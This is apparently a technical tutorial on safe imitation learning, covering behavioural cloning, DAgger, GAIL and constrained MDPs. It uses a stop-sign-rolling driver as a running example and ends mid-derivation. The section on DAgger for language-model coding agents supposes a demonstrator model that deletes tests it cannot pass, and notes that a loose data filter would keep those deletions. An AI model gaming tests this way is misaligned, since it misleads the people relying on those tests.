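# DAgger, GAIL and Safe Imitation Learning from Demonstrators Who Break Safety Constraints

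## Imitation learning and safety constraints

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of a person or program that already does it, called the demonstrator. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that is meant to act as the demonstrator would. The policy under training is called the learner. People use imitation when they can perform a task more easily than they can specify it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. One of the earliest successes was ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon project. Its neural network had only one hidden layer of five units but learned to drive a vehicle from images, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018).

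Researchers usually call the demonstrator an "expert", and Osa and colleagues remark that work on imitation often assumes the demonstrations are optimal, or at least "good". But a demonstrator can be good at a task without being safe. A delivery driver, for example, can be very quick partly because they habitually run stop signs. If the demonstrator breaks a safety rule, a policy that copies them faithfully will break it too, and better copying will not help.

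### States, actions and the task reward

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step t the system is in a state s_t, which describes the situation at that moment. The policy picks an action a_t, and the next state depends (possibly with some randomness) on that state and that action alone. A policy, written π, gives for each state an action or a probability for each action. The sequence of states and actions from one run is a trajectory. A task reward R(s, a) scores each step, and the expected total reward of a policy is

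J_R(π) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

where E_π means the average over the trajectories that π produces. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

In an invented example of this notation, a driver passes 100 stop signs on one trip, stops fully at 70 and rolls through the other 30 at 10 km/h. The state at each moment includes the car's speed, its distance from the stop line and the traffic in view. The action is how hard the driver brakes or accelerates. The whole trip is one trajectory. The task reward is higher the sooner the car arrives, so rolling through a stop sign slightly increases it.

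### Behavioural cloning

The simplest kind of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as a set of worked answers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, sets out the procedure: collect demonstrations, choose a model for the policy, choose a loss that measures the gap between the model's actions and the demonstrator's, and fit the model. This is ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and actions as the correct outputs. For continuous actions such as braking force, one common loss is the average squared gap between the two actions, which Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, use. For a policy that gives probabilities, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

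L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s), summed over the recorded pairs of state and action.

Suppose the policy chooses to stop or roll at each sign, and nothing in the recorded state distinguishes the signs where the driver rolled from those where the driver stopped. If the policy rolls with probability p, its loss over the driver's 70 stops and 30 rolls is −70 log(1 − p) − 30 log p. Setting the derivative to zero gives 70/(1 − p) = 30/p, so p = 0.3. The best possible clone therefore rolls through 30 signs in every 100 on average, the same rate as the driver, because the loss contains no term for whether rolling is allowed.

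A second weakness of cloning is covariate shift, in which the learner's own mistakes lead it into states that the demonstrator never visited, so it has no examples to follow there. *Physical AI* notes that a low imitation error therefore does not guarantee success once the policy is running. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) presents DAgger and GAIL alongside cloning as foundational methods. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the demonstrator labels the states that the learner reaches. GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning) trains the learner to match the demonstrator's distribution of states and actions. Both methods can make the copy more accurate, but they add no information about the safety rule.

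### The constrained Markov decision process

To say that a policy is unsafe, one needs a measure of safety that is separate from the measure of success. A constrained Markov decision process supplies one by adding a second number to each step, the constraint cost C(s, a), which is positive when the action breaks the rule and zero otherwise. The expected total cost of a policy has the same form as its expected reward:

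J_C(π) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ]

The problem is then to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ h, where the budget h is the highest expected total cost the designer will accept. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count this among the most popular ways to write a safety constraint, partly because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so the same tools work on both.

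In the stop-sign example, each roll has a cost of 1. With γ = 1, a roll at the last sign counts as much as a roll at the first. If the recorded trip is typical of the driver, then J_C = 30, which exceeds a budget of h = 5 by 25 rolls.

If a fixed penalty is subtracted from the reward for each roll, the policy rolls whenever the time saved is worth more than the penalty, and it is hard to tell in advance how many rolls a given penalty will produce. A budget sets the acceptable number directly, and the training procedure searches for a penalty that achieves it, which is roughly what Lagrangian methods do.

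Discounting the cost gives late violations little weight. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to J_C, so a policy could be reckless late in a long run and stay well within budget. Some researchers avoid this by discounting the reward but not the cost, as Tomashevskiy (2026) does in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*.

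### A budget on the average and a rule for every step

A budget of 5 limits only the average number of signs a driver rolls through per trip, so very different drivers can satisfy it. One rolls through each of the 100 signs with probability 0.05. Another stops perfectly on nineteen trips out of twenty and rolls through all 100 signs on the twentieth. A third rolls through the same five signs on every trip, including one outside a school. All three have J_C = 5. Tomashevskiy points out more generally that a policy can meet an expected budget and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour, which is unacceptable where a single bad manoeuvre can cause failure.

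A hard constraint requires that C(s_t, a_t) = 0 at every step, with probability 1. None of the three drivers meets it, and the driver in the example violates it at the first roll.

One useful position in between is to limit the probability that a trip contains any violation. Wachi and colleagues connect this limit to a budget with the inequality that the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.05 rolls per trip therefore guarantees that at least 95% of trips have no rolls. A budget of 5 gives no such guarantee, because it only bounds the probability by a number greater than 1. To act as a near-prohibition, a budget has to be far below one violation per trip.

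Another option is to require the total to stay within the budget on every trip, rather than just on average. This can be done by including the remaining budget in the state. The car starts with a budget of 5, loses 1 each time it rolls through a sign, and may not roll once the budget reaches 0, so the remaining signs then fall under a hard constraint. Wachi and colleagues prove that a cumulative limit and a step-by-step limit of this sort are equivalent, and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same idea in a method for training from recorded data. A per-trip limit would stop the driver who rolls through 100 signs on one trip in twenty, but it would still allow a driver to roll through five signs that include the one outside the school.

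Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints which must hold with probability 1 usually give more safety and less reward, and they say the choice depends on the application. A budget seems to suit harms that build up gradually, such as wear on a machine. Rules where one breach can kill somebody are more naturally read as hard constraints, for which a budget is at best a substitute.

Methods also differ in when they enforce the constraint. Many algorithms for cumulative budgets aim to meet the budget only once training has converged, whereas methods built on step-by-step constraints more often try to keep the system safe during training too. Behavioural cloning from existing recordings cannot violate the constraint during training, because the learner takes no actions in the world, but the trained policy must still satisfy it.

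### The problem of an unsafe baseline

In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021) considered a learner that has a set of constraints and a baseline policy, which might come from demonstrations, a teacher or an earlier task. They wrote that using the baseline directly, as DAgger and GAIL do, may produce policies that violate the constraints, because the baseline isn't guaranteed to satisfy them.

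Let π_D be the demonstrator's policy. A learner that imitates the demonstrator perfectly has π = π_D, and so J_C(π) = J_C(π_D). If J_C(π_D) is above h, perfect imitation violates the safety constraint. A perfect copy of the driver, for example, has an expected cost of 30 against a budget of 5.

The word "may" in the original statement is right, though, because the claim is that safety isn't guaranteed, and a particular learner can still turn out safe. An imperfect copy might by luck roll less often than the driver, or it might roll more often. The imitation loss counts either difference as an error.

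Two obvious fixes were already in use by 2021. One adds a weighted imitation term to the objective of reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error using a reward. The other trains a policy by imitation, then improves it by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues object that neither ensures the constraint holds in every episode of learning, and that much of the earlier work on learning from a baseline assumed a safe baseline. Their algorithm, SPACE, uses the baseline as a guide and repeatedly moves the learner's policy back towards the set of policies that meet the budget.

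Andrews and colleagues later restate the problem with a human driver who sometimes exceeds the speed limit or drifts over the lane markings. They also give a case in which the demonstrator does nothing wrong. A robot that learns to walk from recordings of people has a different body, so movements that are safe for a person may not be safe for the robot. Safety therefore depends on the learner's own actions, and a demonstrator who violates no constraints does not guarantee it.

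### Safe, unsafe and mixed demonstrators

The possible failures and their remedies depend on how the demonstrator falls short. "Suboptimal" is too imprecise a term here because it covers both low task reward and high constraint cost.

Some demonstrators are safe but slow, like a driver who stops fully at all 100 signs but waits longer than necessary at each. They stay within the cost budget but are suboptimal on the task reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, use demonstrations that comply with the constraints, so a policy can learn the constraints from them. Copying a safe but slow driver is reasonable, but the learner's own errors can put it over budget. With h = 5, a copy that fails to stop at six of 100 signs exceeds the budget.

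A demonstrator who is fast but unsafe scores well on the task reward but exceeds the budget. In the extreme case, a driver rolls through every stop sign, giving J_C = 100. This driver's recordings contain no example of a full stop, so sorting or reweighting them cannot produce one. Information about the constraint must come from another source, such as a written rule or a second demonstrator.

Most real demonstrators are probably mixed, like the invented driver. The toy experiment of Andrews and colleagues also has a mixed demonstrator, a simulated car that brakes with varying force when a pedestrian steps out and collides in 18% of runs. Mixed recordings contain the right behaviour, but it has to be identified. A known cost function can identify it step by step, by checking the car's speed at the line. Without one, a person can label some recorded runs as non-preferred, meaning examples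 of behaviour to avoid. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) describes an existing method, SafeDICE, that relies on such labels. Labels on whole runs help only if the runs differ. If every trip contains about 30 rolls, there is no clean trip to compare with a bad one.

In August 2023 Elon Musk live-streamed a drive in a Tesla running version 12 of the company's driving software, which learned from videos of human drivers and, according to Musk, had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that the car slowed at one stop sign and drove over the line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, and Musk said regulators had insisted on training the system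 to obey them. These are remarks from a live stream, and one rolling stop does not establish its cause, but a system that faithfully copied such drivers would be expected to behave this way. Tesla's earlier rolling stop, which the company disabled in a 2022 recall, was programmed rather than imitated, and owners had to switch it on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022).

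Whether a demonstrator counts as safe also depends on how the constraint is defined. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page supporting an application to European regulators, describes the network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans". On the same page, Tesla requests permission for the car to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match the surrounding traffic. A driver who keeps pace with fast traffic is unsafe if C penalizes speeding, but may be safe if C penalizes only collisions.

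## Training a policy with DAgger

Covariate shift can make a clone fail even when the demonstrator never breaks a rule. If a careful driver keeps to the middle of the lane throughout a recording, a clone that drifts towards the verge has no example of steering back. More recordings of the same driver will not help much, because that driver never goes near the verge. DAgger collects the missing examples by letting the learner drift and asking the demonstrator what to do from there.

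### How a clone's errors compound

The paper that introduced DAgger, by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, opens with a bound on how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step have a task cost between 0 and 1. In this section J(π) is the expected total task cost of a policy π, without discounting, so lower is better. It is separate from the constraint cost J_C. (For the demonstrator's policy, π_D, the paper writes π*, a symbol that elsewhere usually means an optimal policy.) If a clone disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε of the states that the demonstrator visits, then

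J(π) ≤ J(π_D) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the clone can make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that a mistake can affect. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the clone to a state unlike those in the demonstrations, and every later step has the maximum cost of 1.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the excess over the demonstrator's cost is at most 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total cost of a 100-step run can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound excludes no possible outcome. A clone that agrees with the demonstrator on 99% of the recorded states could still, in principle, fail at almost every step.

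Most clones do better than that, though the compounding is real. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which each output depends on the one before. A predictor with error rate ε when it sees the correct previous output makes, once it has to rely on its own outputs, an expected

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

mistakes. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01 this is about 29 mistakes, where the training error would suggest one.

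### The algorithm

DAgger alternates between running the current policy and retraining it:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy π̂_1.
2. In round i, mix the demonstrator and the learner: π_i = β_i π_D + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each step the demonstrator's action controls the system with probability β_i, and the learner's action controls it otherwise.
3. Run π_i for one or more trajectories of T steps.
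4. Ask the demonstrator for an action in every state visited, whoever was in control at the time.
5. Add these pairs of state and action to the dataset, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return whichever policy in the sequence did best on validation.

DAgger usually sets β_1 = 1, so the demonstrator does all the driving in the first round and the first trained policy is a behavioural clone. DAgger starts to differ from behavioural cloning in the second round. Suppose the clone brakes late and arrives at a stop line at 25 km/h. The original recording has no example of this because the demonstrator never did it. The demonstrator now labels that state, perhaps with "brake hard", and the next policy is trained on a dataset that includes the label. If the demonstrator would instead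 carry on through the junction, DAgger adds the label "carry on" to the dataset in the same way.

### Why the errors stop compounding

The argument has two parts. The first concerns a policy that agrees with the demonstrator on the states the policy itself visits. Let ε be its rate of disagreement there, and let u be the most that one different action can add to the total remaining cost if the demonstrator takes over from the next step. Now picture a series of runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator for the rest. At t = 0 the demonstrator does everything, and at t = T the learner does. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up the T moves gives

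J(π) ≤ J(π_D) + uTε

The second part shows that DAgger finds such a policy. This needs proof because each round of retraining changes the policy, and so changes the states it visits and is judged on. Ross and colleagues treat training as a repeated game, of the kind studied in online learning. In each round the learner chooses a policy, then incurs a loss equal to its disagreement with the demonstrator on the states visited in that round. Its regret is the gap between its average loss over all rounds and the average loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum).

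Let ε_N be the average loss of that best single policy over N rounds. With small regret, the policies in the sequence have an average loss close to ε_N on the states they themselves visited. The best of them can't be worse than the average. So at least one policy in the sequence satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π_D) + uTε_N + O(1)

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T.

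With T = 100, u = 2 and ε_N = 0.01, the excess is at most 2 plus the constant, compared with 100 for cloning. This comparison slightly favors DAgger because it uses 0.01 for two different error rates. Cloning's ε is the error on the demonstrator's states, while DAgger's ε_N is the error on all the states the learner reached over N rounds, which are more varied and may be harder to fit with one policy. Even so, leaving the constant aside, DAgger's bound in this example stays below cloning's until ε_N reaches 0.5.

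More depends on u, which is small if the demonstrator can get back to normal within a few steps of a mistake. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's advantage over cloning disappears. The standard example is driving off a cliff. *Physical AI* gives a more ordinary example, in which a failed attempt can damage an object or leave a robot unable to continue its original plan.

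### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the learner had to steer a kart at fixed speed around a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. A human player supplied the steering labels. The learner was a linear controller that read the game image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and updated the steering five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 labelled images.

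Cloning did not improve with more laps from the human player, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. SMILe is an earlier interactive method that builds a random mixture of policies, and its policy still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. The learner saw only features of the screen and its own recent actions. Stages averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The policy trained with DAgger travelled about 3,000 units per stage before dying, running out of time or finishing, which was further than policies trained with cloning or the other two interactive methods, SMILe and SEARN.

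The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but each time the planner labelled the state with an action that would get Mario out.

Both demonstrators were good at their games, so the experiments show DAgger removing the learner's errors but don't test whether it can correct a demonstrator's. The bound likewise covers only the learner's excess over J(π_D), not J(π_D) itself. A later section applies the bound to constraint cost.

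### Choices to make when running it

**How fast to withdraw the demonstrator.** The simplest schedule sets β to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. Another decays β gradually, for example with β_i = 0.5^(i−1). The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero. In Super Mario Bros., the 0.5 decay did slightly better than the simplest schedule, at 3,030 units against 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest that when the early learner acted alone, Mario got stuck and the dataset filled with near-identical states, while occasional help from the planner freed him to reach more varied ones. A decay of 0.9 was too slow, so performance was still rising when the experiment ended after 20 rounds.

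The β schedule also affects safety during training because DAgger, unlike cloning from existing recordings, repeatedly runs an imperfect policy. A high β reduces this risk but does not remove it. SafeDAgger and other takeover variants (covered in a later section) were built partly to address this risk.

In Super Mario Bros. the planner labelled about 5,000 states a round for 20 rounds, or about 100,000 in all, which would take a person far more effort than it takes a program. People also find it awkward to steer a machine that responds to their controls only some of the time. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026), constant switching between human and learner can make the system oscillate, so many practical versions let the person choose when to take over and hand back control. However, a long human intervention drifts away from the states the learner would have reached.

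Wang and Kantor keep the human's recording clean and generate the missing states afterwards. Their method estimates how far the policy tends to stray from the recorded path, places artificial states at about that distance from it, and computes actions that lead back. In simulated tests, including one in which a robot arm reached for a lever in a cluttered engine room, the method outperformed DAgger-style collection without the added states. However, the tests used a planning program in place of the human, so they don't show how much effort a person would save.

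Another option is to ask for fewer labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, proposed a variant called STAGGER that runs the learner, picks one state at random from the run, gets a label for it and updates at once. They compared it with cloning at equal labelling cost, assuming that an interactive label costs C times as much as one recorded pair of state and action. Their guarantee for STAGGER is better than the one for cloning when C is well below R/μ, where R is the largest total reward in a run and μ plays the same role as u. With R = 100 and μ = 2, STAGGER has the better guarantee even if an interactive label costs many times as much as a recorded pair, as long as C is well below 50. On several simulated robot-control tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labelled states.

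If the demonstrator is a slow program, DAgger mainly takes computing time instead of human effort. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) describes learners that imitate optimisation solvers. DAgger more than doubled the training time for one learner, and for another it required solving an optimisation problem at each new state. DAgger gave meaningful gains only when the demonstrator was the solver with full information. The gains with two other solvers were marginal, so it is sensible to try a few rounds before committing to twenty.

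**Which errors to penalise.** DAgger's standard loss counts all disagreements with the demonstrator equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a learner that drives along a cliff edge. Once the car has gone over, the demonstrator's action is always to go straight on, which is very easy to predict, so a policy that drives off immediately could have a low imitation loss.

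AggreVaTe, an alternative to DAgger, also records how much errors cost. It runs the learner up to a random moment, tries an action, and then has the demonstrator finish the run. The training signal is the total cost from that moment on, so an action that leads over the cliff gets a very high cost. Unlike ordinary DAgger, AggreVaTe requires someone to measure costs. It can also mislead a weak learner. If a skilled demonstrator can take a narrow cliff road safely, AggreVaTe will rate that road highly, even when every policy available to the learner would fall off it and there is a longer, safer road.

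DAgger's guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or one picked from it at random. It doesn't extend to the last policy unless the states visited have stopped changing much from round to round, so it is worth saving every policy and comparing them on fresh runs in which the learner has sole control. Accuracy on the demonstrator's recordings is a poor basis for the choice because it measures performance on the states the demonstrator visited, rather than those the learner reaches. If the goal is a safe policy, agreement with the demonstrator and task score are also poor substitutes for a count of constraint violations.

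### When cloning is enough

For more than a decade, the contrast between T² and T was the textbook reason to prefer DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap disappears if cloning uses the log loss, the negative log-likelihood given earlier. Take a demonstrator that always chooses the same action in the same state, and suppose its policy is one of B policies that the learner can represent. Then cloning from n recorded runs falls short of the demonstrator's expected reward by at most about

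R log B / n

where R is again the largest total reward in a run. T does not appear. With a million candidate policies, log B is about 14, so 1,000 recorded runs would bring the shortfall to roughly 1.4% of R, up to a constant factor.

The two results are compatible because the 2011 bound covers only the damage done by a given error rate ε, while Foster and colleagues also considered how small ε will be. A run of 100 steps supplies 100 labels, so longer runs give the learner more data, and the error per step falls as T grows. This works when the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If it has separate parameters for each step, log B grows with T and the dependence on length returns.

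Under these conditions, no interactive method can improve on cloning in general when the expert's labeling is measured in whole runs. The limit doesn't apply to Li and Zhang's result for STAGGER, which counts individual labels. The conditions also commonly fail in other ways in practice.

One is that the learner can't represent the demonstrator's policy, as when a small network imitates a large one. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, proved that interaction has a distinct benefit in this case. Their algorithm, OVI, assumes only that the learner can represent the demonstrator's value function, meaning the expected total reward from taking a given action and then following the demonstrator. The value function can be much simpler than the policy, for instance when the demonstrator picks among equally good actions in some complicated way. They also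 proved that, under this assumption alone, any method that learns only from recordings needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy.

In simulated control tasks with a demonstrator network 64 units wide, OVI outperformed cloning and DAgger, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much narrower than the demonstrator's. But OVI trains the learner to match the demonstrator's total reward through any behavior that achieves it, so the learner may be unsafe even if the demonstrator is perfectly safe.

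Continuous actions are another exception, which matters for robots and cars. A learner can't reproduce a steering angle exactly, as it can a choice of button. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that the log-loss result needs a kind of closeness to the demonstrator that is infeasible with continuous actions. Small deviations then compound. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5%, one centimetre would become 1.3 metres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the controlled system is stable. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of states avoid the problem, which favours collecting data as DAgger does, although the paper leaves the value of online interaction as an open question.

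### DAgger for language-model agents

A language model working as an agent has the same problem as the kart. It reads files, runs commands and edits code over dozens of turns, and an early mistake can lead it into a situation that no demonstration covers. Li, Qiang and colleagues applied DAgger to agents that fix bugs in real software projects in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026). The demonstrator was a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the learners were two smaller models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The state was the full history of the task, and an action was one full turn, including any reasoning and the command to run.

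At each turn, a random draw with probability β decided whether the demonstrator's action or the learner's was carried out. The demonstrator supplied a label either way. Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks each, with β at 1.0, then 0.8, then 0.6 for the remaining three. The researchers tested the results on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which a fix counts only if it passes the project's tests:

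| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Behavioural cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, demonstrator finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The lead over on-policy distillation is 3.9 points for the smaller learner, or about 18 tasks. If the two scores were independent samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Chance is a less likely explanation because the methods rank in the same order for both learners. The lead over cloning is larger, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

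A more direct test of covariate shift supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues let the 4B learner work alone and measured how far its choices diverged from the demonstrator's in the situations it reached. The clone's divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training, while the DAgger learner's fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

The original guarantee does not cover this version, because it requires the average β to tend to zero and here β never drops below 0.6. When β is 0.6, the learner has only a 1% chance of controlling five given turns in a row, so the training data includes few of the long unaided stretches that the learner faces in use. Li and colleagues kept the demonstrator involved because a weak learner on its own often fails early, and it learns little from labels on a hopeless run.

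Their clone learned only from runs in which the demonstrator's fix passed the tests. The filter on the DAgger data was looser and required only that the run end in a valid submission. If the demonstrator tended, for example, to delete tests it could not get to pass, this filter would keep those deletions as training labels.

### On-policy distillation and noisy demonstrators

On-policy distillation, the closest rival in the table, is a near relative of DAgger. The learner does all the acting, which corresponds to β = 0 from the start. Instead of supplying an action to copy, the demonstrator scores the learner's own output, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Training then reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence in each state s,

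Σ_a π(a | s) log [ π(a | s) / π_D(a | s) ]

which is large when the learner favours actions that the demonstrator finds improbable. This requires access to the demonstrator's probabilities, which the providers of closed models may not release. DAgger needs only the demonstrator's answers. Distillation also tends to start slowly, for the reason that led Li and colleagues to keep β high. After about 3,000 training samples, it had brought the 4B learner to 13% on a 100-task subset of the benchmark, compared with 20% for DAgger.

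Both losses, like the cloning loss, are lowest when the learner's probabilities equal the demonstrator's, so more rounds of interaction will not stop the learner from copying the stop-sign driver's habit.

Interaction can help correct one kind of demonstrator error. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a demonstrator that follows a good policy but at each step, with probability η, acts on random noise instead. The aim is to match the good policy. From recordings alone, the number of runs required grows like (1 − η)^(−T), since a run is clean only if none of its T steps goes wrong. With η = 0.2 and T = 100, about one run in five billion is clean. If the learner can query the demonstrator in the states it reaches itself, the number of runs grows only with T², provided the noise level and distribution are known. The learner can keep following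 a good course of action while the demonstrator's occasional errors average out. In tests on modular addition and mathematics problems, a version of on-policy distillation built on this idea did about as well as cloning and standard distillation when noise was low, and much better when it was high.

When the noise is unknown, the result requires the good policy to be deterministic and η(1 + ρ) to be less than 1, where ρ is the highest probability of any one action under the noise. The stop-sign driver meets these conditions if we treat stopping as the good policy and rolling as the noise, because then η = 0.3, ρ = 1 and η(1 + ρ) = 0.6. A learner that trains on this assumption will stop at every sign. So would a clone that always took the more frequent action, because a roll at one sign has no effect on the next. The correction comes from assuming that the more common action is right. That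 assumption fails for a driver who rolls through 60% of signs. It also fails for one who rolls through 30% but always at the same quiet junctions, provided the learner can tell those junctions from the others.

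## Training a policy with GAIL

DAgger needs the demonstrator to label new states during training, whereas GAIL, like behavioural cloning, uses only a fixed set of recordings from the demonstrator. However, GAIL requires the learner to act in the real world or a simulator throughout training. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the learner gets a higher reward when the two are harder to distinguish. If the learner rolls through fewer stop signs than the demonstrator, the discriminator can use that difference to tell them apart, so GAIL trains the learner to roll through more.

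### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) derives GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from the demonstrator's behaviour a cost function c(s, a) that makes this behaviour look better than any alternative. The inferred cost c is a guess at what the demonstrator was trying to avoid. It is unrelated to the constraint cost C, which the designer specifies.

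The version that Ho and Ermon use solves

max_c { min_π ( E_π[c(s, a)] − H(π) ) − E_{π_D}[c(s, a)] }

where E_π[c(s, a)] is short for the expected discounted total of c over a run. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, the expected total of −log π(a | s), which is higher the more randomly the policy acts. For each candidate c, the inner minimum is the best that any policy can do. The outer search picks the c under which the demonstrator compares best with that minimum.

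The stop-sign driver can be modeled as choosing separately at each sign whether to roll or stop. If the two cost the same, the entropy term makes a 50% rolling rate best. The driver rolls at only 30% of signs, so the search raises the cost of rolling. When rolling costs 0.5 more than stopping, the best policy rolls at 38% of signs. The search ends when the difference reaches log(70/30) ≈ 0.85, because the best policy then rolls at 30% of signs, as the driver does. The resulting cost function describes a driver who mildly dislikes rolling, and doesn't show that rolling is forbidden.

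Each new candidate for c requires solving a reinforcement learning problem to find its best policy. This takes a line of algebra when there is one choice between two options, but for a car it means training a driving policy to completion, adjusting c slightly, and training again. In the survey *Imitation Learning*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2022) give this inner loop as a reason such methods can be impractical for real-world problems. The result is a cost function, so the user still has to train a policy on it. Ho and Ermon looked for a way to learn the final policy directly.

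### Matching the occupancy measure

Their route goes through the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

With γ = 1, the driver's trip has an occupancy of 30 for rolling at a sign and 70 for stopping at one. The expected total of any cost is then a weighted sum:

E_π[c(s, a)] = Σ ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a), summed over all pairs of state and action.

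The same identity holds for the constraint cost, J_C(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) C(s, a), so a policy that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure also matches the demonstrator's J_C.

Ho and Ermon's main result concerns inverse reinforcement learning with a regulariser ψ(c), a penalty on cost functions that keeps the search from fitting the quirks of a small set of recordings. Suppose someone recovers a cost this way and then runs reinforcement learning on it. The resulting policy solves

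min_π { ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_D) − H(π) }

where ρ_D is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_D) = max_c { Σ (ρ_π − ρ_D) c − ψ(c) }

ψ* is the largest advantage the demonstrator can have over the learner under any cost function, after subtracting the penalty for using that function. The two-stage procedure amounts to making the learner's occupancy measure close to the demonstrator's, and ψ determines how closeness is measured.

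Without regularisation, the learner must match the demonstrator exactly, so that ρ_π = ρ_D. If the learner visits some state-action pair more often than the demonstrator does, raising the cost of that pair can make the demonstrator's advantage arbitrarily large. The published proof assumes that the demonstrator visits every pair at least occasionally. In the stop-sign example, reinforcement learning on the recovered difference of 0.85 reproduces the rolling rate of 30%.

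Exact matching is of little use in practice. Recordings cover a tiny fraction of the possible states, and an exact match would make the learner avoid everything outside them, including good actions. It would also impose a separate condition for every state-action pair. Earlier methods instead allowed only costs that are weighted sums of a few hand-picked features, such as speed or distance from the kerb. Those methods scale to large problems, but the learner matches only the averages of the chosen features. If the features don't include stopping at signs, matching them does little to control how often the learner rolls through them.

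### A regulariser that becomes a classifier

Ho and Ermon chose a regulariser that allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, and charges

ψ(c) = E_{π_D}[ −c(s, a) − log(1 − e^{c(s, a)}) ]

The charge grows without limit as c approaches zero, so it discourages cost functions that make the demonstrator's own actions expensive.

The reason for this odd formula appears when one writes c = log D, with D(s, a) between 0 and 1. The charge becomes −log D − log(1 − D), averaged over the demonstrator's pairs. On substituting it into the definition of ψ*, the two terms in E_{π_D}[log D] cancel, which leaves

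ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_D) = max_D { E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_{π_D}[log(1 − D(s, a))] }

This is the usual objective for training a classifier to output a high D for the learner's pairs and a low D for the demonstrator's. The classifier is called the discriminator, a name taken from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates samples, such as images, and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

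For each pair, the best D follows from setting the derivative of ρ_π log D + ρ_D log(1 − D) to zero:

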